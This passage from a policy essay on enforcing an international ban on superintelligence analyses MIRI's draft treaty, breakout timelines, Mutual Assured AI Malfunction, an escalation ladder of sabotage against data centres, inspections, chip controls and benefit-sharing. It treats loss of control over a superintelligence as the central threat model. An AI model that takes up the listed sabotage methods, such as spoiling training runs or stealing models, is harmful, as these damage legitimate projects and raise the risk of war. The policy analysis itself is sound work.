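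The same reasoning applies to states that leave the treaty. A member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must ship its registered chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it remains subject to Protective Actions if it works on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

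A government planning a breakout has little reason to announce it a year ahead. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that they left out of the text. For example, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or members could keep important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it.

### Twelve days

A cheat's lead depends on how many chips it has. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, which comes to about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of N chips therefore reaches the ban threshold in roughly

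10²⁴ / (N × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹ / N seconds.

This is about two years for 16 chips, the largest cluster that may go unregistered, which is partly why the drafters set the limit there. The table also gives their rough judgement of how hard each size of cluster would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | hard |
| 100 | 117 days | starting to get hard |
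| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | easy |

The middle row is the most worrying. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Suppose a member secretly starts a run on 1,000 chips and, optimistically, another member notices at once. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. Even if the Council decides instantly, six days have passed and the run is half finished. But the Council has no deadline, and the United States and China must both agree,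 even when the site belongs to one of them. The accused state also has a say in who the inspectors are. These delays, plus any sanctions and any strike, have to fit into the remaining five or six days. A cluster of more than about 1,950 chips would finish the same run before the inspectors could insist on entering, and one of 10,000 would finish before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint.

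These deadlines do not apply to a non-member state, which has not agreed to answer questions or admit anyone. Members would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and informants.

The exception for "time-sensitive situations" would probably cover most important cases, and members would often skip the gentler steps. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that members would wait for a ruling before acting, but they accept that even five days may be too long.

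Members would also have to act before training ends. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a finished model can run on a handful of chips, and the largest openly available ones take up only about a terabyte. A later strike might destroy the building but miss copies of the model elsewhere, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The cheat could also divide its 1,000 chips among 63 sites, each with no more than 16, and train across the internet. The agreement forbids such distributed training, but the methods are improving, and members would have to find 63 small sites instead of one.

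On the other hand, crossing 10²⁴ operations does not create a superintelligence. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that mark by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. If real danger began at 10²⁶ operations, a figure invented for illustration, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it, and members would have plenty of time to negotiate.

That margin shrinks as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the slow rate, the danger point would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and at the fast rate in about 13 months. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to police than data centres. If the research ban works, members have time to follow the agreement's procedures, but if it fails, they may have to choose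 between striking on thin evidence and striking too late.

### Would leaders carry out the threat?

A leader who signed the agreement might still refuse to order an attack on another country. Barnett, who also helped write the draft, lists weak enforcement among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He replies that leaders worried enough to hold back their own AI industry would probably also be worried enough to stop another country's. He considers weak enforcement reversible, whereas he thinks progress in algorithms is almost impossible to undo.

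Barnett's reply is reasonable for the founding members but weaker for those that join later. A state that joins for cheap computing power and technical help may not fear superintelligence at all, so these inducements may bring in members who would never fight for the ban. Fighting also demands a greater sacrifice than restricting AI at home, because a member that bombs a nuclear state could lose a city in retaliation, not just money and growth.

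In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky considers a hard case in which North Korea, with around 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China are terrified, and that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea's leaders would respond with a nuclear attack, since they know how that would end for them, but he would support the strike even if they might.

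Whether that makes sense depends partly on how dangerous the particular run is. Let x be the chance that it would kill everyone, r the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, and N the number of deaths in that war. If the strike is certain to stop the run, it saves lives on average when

x × 8 billion > r × N.

If r is 5 per cent and N is 1.6 billion, both invented figures, x has to be above 1 per cent. A run just over the treaty limit would almost certainly fall far short of that, given how many models have passed the limit without disaster. Yudkowsky answers that the strike would protect the whole ban as well as stop one run, because an unpunished breach could bring the ban down. He may be right, but North Korea's leaders could reasonably doubt that an American president would risk the destruction of Seattle to uphold the precedent that breaches are punished.

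Article XII makes action more likely in one respect, because a single willing member is enough. If six powers each have a 30 per cent chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. If all six had to agree, the chance would be less than 0.1 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is too optimistic, however, because the powers would not decide independently. They would see much of the same intelligence and fear the same retaliation, and each might wait for another to take the risk.

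### Writing strikes into a treaty

No nonproliferation treaty openly permits its members to bomb a state that breaks the rules, let alone one that never signed. Defence pacts such as NATO's do promise force, but only after an attack. Critics worry that a treaty that permitted strikes would make them look normal.

Scher and colleagues accept that similar agreements leave the possibility of force unstated, but they want it in writing because their agreement depends on deterrence and because a written rule can also set limits. MIRI adds in the *Summary* that governments that understand the danger may attack one another's projects whatever a treaty says. Inspections and a dispute procedure would give them an alternative. Yudkowsky argues that vague warnings are themselves dangerous. He cites one view of 1939, that Hitler took Britain's polite wording about Poland as a sign that it would not fight.

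The drafters also think that a ban on superintelligence has to be stricter than the nuclear rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived although India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, but the drafters believe humanity would not survive a single failure of the AI ban. Much of the case for an open licence depends on that belief, and a government that puts the risk of extinction at, say, 1 per cent could sensibly want the inspections without the airstrikes. States have attacked nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran without any treaty's permission, so strikes can happen without a licence. A licence would make them less politically risky, because other members would have promised not to retaliate. That would make the threat of force more believable and an unwise strike easier to order.

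In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), one of the people behind the MAGIC consortium, proposes much the same ban without a licence to use force. Miotti suggests that members could respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, and does not mention strikes. Governments would find such a treaty easier to sign. But a frightened government could still claim self-defence and bomb a data centre, and the treaty would not limit its aims, require it to explain itself or commit other states to restraint.

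### Who judges the evidence

Under Article XII, the state that wants to strike decides whether its own evidence is credible. Letting six powers each make that decision makes action against a real threat more likely, but it also makes mistakes more likely. If each power has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless site for a forbidden one, and they again judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The United States and Britain made such a mistake about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

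Data centres are easy to misjudge because legal and forbidden work can run on the same chips. Power use and heat give outside observers some clues, but Scher and colleagues expect that telling the difference reliably would require cameras, measurements and inspectors on site. Members would have none of these in a hostile non-member state, where they would be most likely to use force.

A government might also act in bad faith and call an attack on a commercial or military rival a Protective Action. The bans on conquest and regime change would make the crudest pretexts harder to defend, and any member can lodge a complaint about misuse. But the public statement need not contain evidence, and the review comes after the target has been destroyed. To reduce this risk, the treaty could require the acting state to show its evidence to the technical body, which would publish an opinion within days.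 It could also bar members of the Executive Council from voting on their own conduct. Requiring approval before a strike would prevent more errors, but it would bring back the veto and use up time that members may not have.

The rules are least convincing when one of the two founders would use force against the other. If China had credible evidence of a secret American training run, Article XII would allow it to bomb a data centre in Texas, and the United States would already have promised not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine an American president keeping that promise, or a Chinese leader relying on it.

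## The case for deterrence between great powers without a central body

Even an American president who would never keep a promise to tolerate a Chinese strike might fear one. China could warn Washington that it would wreck any American AI project that looked likely to bring lasting dominance, and Washington could give Beijing the same warning, without either signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

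They think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force, and they expect a project that seeks a monopoly to provoke an attack before it finishes. Their plan therefore depends on force, but national governments hold all of it and decide for themselves when to use it.

### Why a rival's project looks dangerous

An American superintelligence would threaten China even if its makers kept control of it. The United States might use it to design weapons that could find China's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a shield that could stop its missiles. China would then have no nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a great power would see such a project as a danger to its survival and try to disable it.

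The route to superintelligence that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of work would fit into a year, and a small lead would matter much more. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. At ten times the pace, the leader could make five years' worth of progress in six months.

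Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country would get so far ahead. A trained model is a set of files that a rival might steal, and they think governments could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. They may be right, but a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose everything could still attack.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend a large data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Many AI companies also have weak security, so one unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program might be enough to spy on them. The table shows their escalation ladder, the steps a state could take until the project stopped.

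| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often, stealing the model |
| Open cyberattack | disrupting a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical strike | bombing a data centre or the power plant that supplies it |
| Wider hostilities | attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

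To keep a limited attack from turning into a war, governments would explain in advance which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The idea of leaving them unfortified comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

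### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a country that launches nuclear weapons can expect its victim to destroy it in return. That is deterrence by punishment, and it works because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, in which a state disables a rival's AI project before it produces anything dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

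They call this preemption. The word usually means force against an attack that is about to happen, whereas preventive force answers a danger that may arise later. Sabotaging a training run that might lead to new weapons a year from now is closer to preventive force, and the original paper used the term "preventive sabotage".

The threat to wreck a rival's data centre is in one respect easier to believe than a nuclear threat. A government that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's, whereas wrecking a data centre may remove the danger, though the attacker may have to strike again each time the rival rebuilds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the standard response.

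### What the target stands to lose

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research institute RAND, had raised a more basic problem within days of the paper's release. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether rivals sabotage it or it gives in and stops, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

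In the deterrence model, stopping is worth 0, so C measures how much worse sabotage is than stopping. If the two are equally bad, C is 0 and the threshold B/(B + C) is 100 per cent. The state then goes ahead if it has any chance of success. For the dominance-seeker in the earlier example, with B at 360, a C of 4 gives a threshold of 360/364, or about 99 per cent, so detection and disruption would have to be nearly certain to deter it.

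The size of C depends on the kind of sabotage. If a training run is spoiled, the developer loses some weeks of work but keeps the chips, so C is close to 0. A missile destroys chips that the owner could have used for ordinary services, so C may be billions of dollars. Threats against a country's power grid or navy would raise C much further. The mildest steps on the ladder therefore deter the least, and they mainly serve to cause delay.

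Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even against a state that kept racing. Early sabotage would show the state that its rivals were serious and force it to spend time and money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, its rivals would know what it was after and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would carry on under such pressure. Their reply makes a reasonable case that sabotage can slow a rival down. It is less convincing that sabotage can make the rival stop, because stronger measures against a nuclear power bring back the danger of war that the gentler steps were supposed to avoid.

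David Abecassis, who also helped draft MIRI's treaty, describes strategy exercises that simulate this contest in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other in secret, and both continue to develop AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen even missile strikes stop that development in an exercise, though he admits that his sample is small.

### Seeing the project in time

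A saboteur also has to find the right project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres reveals too little, because progress also comes from better algorithms and training data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built for much less money than leading American models. Progress might come in bursts too short for spies to notice, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying could itself cause trouble, because a government that catches a foreign agent can't easily tell whether the agent came to measure its progress or steal its methods.

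Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if forbidden projects were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 large data centres, 10 of which contain a forbidden project. A rival's spies correctly flag 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag 19 of the other 190, an error rate of 10 per cent in each group. Only 9 of the 28 flagged sites, about a third, would contain a forbidden project, so a government that bombed all 28 would mostly be bombing harmless sites.

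Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes ways to improve visibility. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But such a doctrine could make officials see an attack on a foreign data centre as a normal option, which would make an attack on thin evidence more likely. Abecassis also notices that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

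Abecassis's main worry is that the trigger would come too late. Hendrycks says rivals should not allow, for example, thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. Abecassis argues that by then rivals might have only days or weeks left. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between the start of such research and superintelligence, and that inspections would make earlier limits possible.

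The trigger is also unclear, because fully automated research differs only by degree from research that people do with a lot of AI help. AI agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A company could raise AI's share of the work from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent without obviously breaking a rule on any particular day. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas foreign spies could easily miss the point at which human researchers stopped contributing.

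Abecassis would prefer to act much earlier, by limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or the number that anyone can gather in one place. Outsiders could check such limits far more easily, but the limits would also delay a lot of useful AI.

### Who did it, and whether it worked

A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be almost certain of hitting back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that sabotage offers no comparable certainty. A developer may never learn who corrupted its training run, and the run may recover.

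Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, since a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. This is fair, but anonymous attacks fit badly with their hope that each step of escalation will serve as a warning. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault receives no warning, and a government that blames Russia for a Chinese attack may retaliate against Russia.

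Their case is weaker on reliability, which matters more for denial than for punishment. When C is close to 0, d has to be close to 100 per cent. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild, move its training runs elsewhere or spread them over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that AI projects are highly exposed today and add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. However, the victim also learns from each attack where its defences are weak. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the possibility that repeated sabotage would gradually stop working.

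The victim might also deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore refrain from sabotage because they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war.

Delaney, one of these critics, later estimated the probability of each step in the chain of events in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a superintelligence held only by the United States to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's guesses,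 and he accepts that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

### Responses in 2026

Later critics have mostly looked for ways to make sabotage unnecessary. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would justify a war. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to hide, disperse and defend its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI harder to disrupt and do not try to slow progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the opposite advice and treats fortifying a data centre as a provocation. Stronger defences would make an attack less tempting but would do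 little to stop either country from building AI it could not control.

Reassuring a rival might also prevent an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that no state could trust a rival's promise not to misuse superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether the United States could earn that trust, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Patell and Guest admit that such a promise would be hard to believe if breaking it brought enormous gains, or if a later president might have different aims. But China may be unsure that dominance is possible, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. In that case, even partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. In the model, reassurance lowers L, the loss from holding back while a rival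 continues.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear rival over AI work that looks harmless. They think this could change if either country saw the other's AI improving explosively. If they are right, governments would be least willing to strike early, when a strike has the best chance of working. By the time they were most willing, it might already be too late.

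### What an international body could add

Barnett and Scher call this kind of world the "Threat of Sabotage". They argue that it is stable only if rivals can detect and stop a dangerous project before it achieves breakout. Suppose, again with invented figures, that breakout takes 90 days, and a rival needs 60 days to detect the project, 20 to decide and 30 to disrupt it. The rival needs 110 days in total, so it is 20 days late. If inspectors cut detection time from 60 days to 20, the total falls to 70 and the threat becomes believable.

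An international body could provide those inspectors without having any soldiers. Its members could also agree on limits in advance, such as a maximum number of chips or a ban on fully automated AI research, so that each government would know what its rivals would not tolerate. Shared evidence would make it harder for one state to act by mistake or on a pretext. In the example with 200 data centres, if inspections cut the rate of wrong flags from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, they would leave about 2 false alarms for every 9 correct ones.

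Inspections would also solve a security problem. Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for foreign governments to spy on them. With official inspectors, a laboratory could lock out everyone else. Members could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some data centres or banning them from bunkers and submarines. With enough of these changes, the arrangement would look much like the internationally agreed halt that Barnett and Scher prefer. In their judgement, the risk of war is high under threats of sabotage and low under such a halt, though the low rating assumes that countries can agree on a halt.

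Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification and think it would make deterrence more stable. Unlike most supporters of a treaty, they think deterrence should come first, because they believe states will accept inspectors only once they fear sabotage. Even then, a great power could ignore what the inspectors found. Clear public evidence of a forbidden project might also force a cautious government either to attack a nuclear rival or to admit that its threat had been a bluff.

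### States too weak to sabotage anyone

Most countries could not seriously damage an American or Chinese AI project, so they could not credibly threaten one. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger Kenya and Chile as much as China, but they would have to rely on the United States and China to restrain each other. As Delaney describes it, MAIM's supporters hope the two powers will develop superintelligence slowly and together. The two might then jointly dominate every other country, even if neither could dominate the other.

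A weak state that hosted a forbidden project would be an easy target because it could not retaliate. The great powers would probably enforce their rules most reliably against small countries, which is the inequality Koravin complained about in 1961.

Some states are weak in AI but well armed. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it cannot compete in AI. The danger is greatest if a nuclear state can't get into its rivals' computer networks, because it would then lose the milder options and have to choose between protesting and doing something drastic. The most extreme option on Delaney's list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics across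 the continent.

An international body could give weaker states a vote on the thresholds, access to the evidence and the right to request inspections. A government that learned of a secret project could then report it without having to threaten anyone. But if the body had no military capacity of its own, it would still need a great power to act on the report, and it could do little if the United States and China both wanted the project to continue.

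## The case that enforcement does not need military power

Governments follow international rules on post and air traffic even though no army enforces them, because each government gains by following them as long as the others do. Some writers think limits on AI could work in much the same way. These writers expect states to hold back because they fear the technology, cannot get the chips, want a share of the benefits or do not want to become outcasts. If the writers are right, a body with inspectors and no soldiers might be enough to enforce the limits.

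### A race that nobody should want

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of Americans who want to build superintelligence before China does. They assume that the first state to have it could defeat any rival, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the winner. Rivals would have good reason to attack the leading project before it finished. Its makers might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, overpower any army. The few people in charge of the system could also overpower their own government, so winning the race might end a democracy.

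Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other holds back but prefers to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

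Let p be the chance, in one government's opinion, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

A government would therefore need only a little over 11 per cent confidence in its rival, which inspectors could provide even if they missed a lot.

The table in the paper seems to have two of these payoffs swapped. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0. Restraint would then be worth 2 + 8p and racing 1 − p, so restraint would always be better and neither state would need to trust the other. But Katzke and Futerman write that a state should race if its rival does, so they must have meant the order used here.

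The payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, T. If the other payoffs stay the same, p must exceed 1/(11 − T).

| How a leader sees racing alone | T | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous (the paper's figure) | 2 | 11% |
| Risky but rewarding | 7 | 25% |
| Nearly as good as joint restraint | 9 | 50% |
| Safe and winnable | 12 | no level is enough |

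A leader who thinks that superintelligence is safe and that the race is winnable is in a prisoner's dilemma, and will race even if the rival is certain not to. Such a leader may also find a joint race less frightening. If the payoff from racing alone (T) is 9 and a joint race is worth 5 instead of 1, the confidence a leader needs that the rival will hold back, before holding back too, rises from 50 to 83 per cent.

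Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States would race to build superintelligence. Its leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own system if they race, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider as bad as losing control. Inspections could change their minds by cutting the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Fear of a Chinese attack could also change their minds, because racing would become the more dangerous choice if it also carried a chance of ruinous war above about 11 per cent.

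The argument relies heavily on this fear. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes, for two reasons. Under the trust dilemma, no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that the others were not building it. The prospect of conflict also "may be enforcement enough". In their account, therefore, the body can do without its own weapons partly because its members have many.

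Their argument also covers only superintelligence. They expect a treaty on military AI in general to fail because civilian and military systems look too alike. They would leave drones and cyberweapons to separate agreements. A somewhat better drone is unlikely to destroy the country that builds it. *Global, selective, or both?* (2026) treats the contest in AI weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, in which one country's weapons give the others a reason to build their own. That seems the better description of the weapons states are building now.

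### Letting inspectors in

Even governments that want restraint need to check on each other. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, despite the high cost of arming, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy where to attack. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other unsafe, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

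A simplified version of their model shows how much inspectors must see. Suppose that a state that cheats has a chance λ of getting the forbidden weapon in a given period. If it has not yet succeeded, inspectors have a chance τ of catching it. The weapon is worth G more to the state than being punished, the attempt costs k, and the agreement can offer it at most S. Leaving out the discount on later gains, the state complies if

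[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

If λ is 0.2, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 30 (all invented values), inspectors need at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If inspections that thorough would also give the enemy the information it needs to destroy the state's missiles, the state will refuse them and no agreement is possible.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. His secrecy helped convince Washington that he still had the weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft, which inspectors would have had to check. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries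 in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

Their theory suggests that cyberweapons would be very hard to limit because they are small and resemble civilian software. Superintelligence should be easier to limit because satellites can detect a large data centre, though not what its chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman propose making inspections less dangerous by keeping the largest training clusters separate from computers that serve the armed forces.

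AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, walk through data centres and read messages, code and computing logs, but could not change anything. In response to worries about secrecy, the paper says that spies can already steal most of what an AI company knows. That is probably true of trade secrets, but an inspector who learns how a data centre is cooled and which engineers matter most also learns how to sabotage it, which is the danger that concerns Coe and Vaynman. The proposal also does not depend wholly on consent. If either country refused access, the other could fall back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs, which is close to MAIM.

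Governments might accept such intrusion only at unusual moments. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### Cutting off the chips

Members could also refuse to sell an outsider what it needs to build advanced AI. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.

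*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls need not affect phones or cars.

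Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppliers would give every advanced chip an identity number and report each sale to a register. If a chip went missing, its last recorded owner would be responsible. Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would arrive slightly late if smugglers had moved the chip from Europe to China. Some chips might also need regular permission to keep running, which members could withhold. In the final stage, members would sell large quantities of chips only to states whose AI rules had passed review by an international agency.

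Cutting off the supply of chips could be very effective against a country with no chip industry. If its weaponised AI project can't get enough chips, the project fails, much as it would after a successful strike, but no one is killed.

Denying China chips can no longer hold it to a training limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, though it might still hinder much larger training runs. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That was a small number compared with Nvidia's output, but even if each chip did only half the work of an H100, together they would pass the treaty's limit in under three hours.

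China may eventually escape the controls on machinery too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although it had not yet made a working chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese AI researchers as "incredibly inventive" despite having far less computing power than Americans. Each improvement in their methods reduces the number of chips they need.

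The suppliers also have to want to enforce the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

Belfield expects outsiders to fall behind quickly because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. That holds in a race, where everyone else keeps buying better chips, but under a ban members would stop at a fixed limit, which an outsider's old chips could still exceed. If, for illustration, 10 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, a stock of 100,000 would still have about 59,000 working after five years. Cutting off supply after a state had bought its chips would therefore have little effect for years.

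### Offering outsiders a share

A body can also offer states benefits for not building AGI themselves. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The United States and eight other founders would build AGI together and ban large training runs elsewhere in their territory. Outsiders that agreed to stop training the most advanced models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the project's equity. Outsiders that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

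The proposal reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified and the project were worth $10 trillion, an invented figure, Kenya would get about $6 billion, or around a twentieth of its annual output, for giving up something it was never likely to build. China would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity. That would be worth $90 billion, about half a per cent of its annual output. China could buy more equity by joining, but the United States would keep 52 per cent of the votes, enough for most decisions.

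For China, then, the promise about sovereignty would matter much more than the money, and it would have to accept that promise from a project under American control. Goldstein and Salib instead want the United States and China to jointly back a single AI laboratory. This would give China a better reason to stop, but winning support in Washington would be even harder.

Belfield's agreement would also reward compliance, because a state that passed review could import advanced chips in bulk. That access might well persuade large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to accept the rules. He admits that these buyers could also resent the rules, as many states resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for letting some countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others.

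Trade penalties and lost benefits have a weakness that a successful strike does not, because the project can continue. Let b be the value of the benefits, C the cost of sanctions and q the chance that members discover the project and respond. A state that goes ahead gets the prize B either way. If members respond, it also loses b and pays C. It will hold back only if

q(b + C) > B.

In the earlier example, the drone-builder's B is 10. If b is 5, C is 10 and q is 80 per cent, the left side is 12, which is more than B, so the state complies. The dominance-seeker's B is 360, so with the same q, b and C together would have to exceed 450, more than 11 times the loss from the original strike. Benefits and sanctions can therefore persuade a state with a modest ambition to comply, but hardly one that expects to rule the world. Chip controls can do better if they stop the project.

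### A treaty that relies on reputation

*Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposes a broader treaty in which states would promise to give up war itself, partly to keep any country from using a superintelligence to dominate the others or from attacking a rival that was building one. The treaty would take effect after 40 ratifications. Its main text is largely symbolic, but each state would also have to accept at least one of five protocols.

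| Protocol | What a state promises | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
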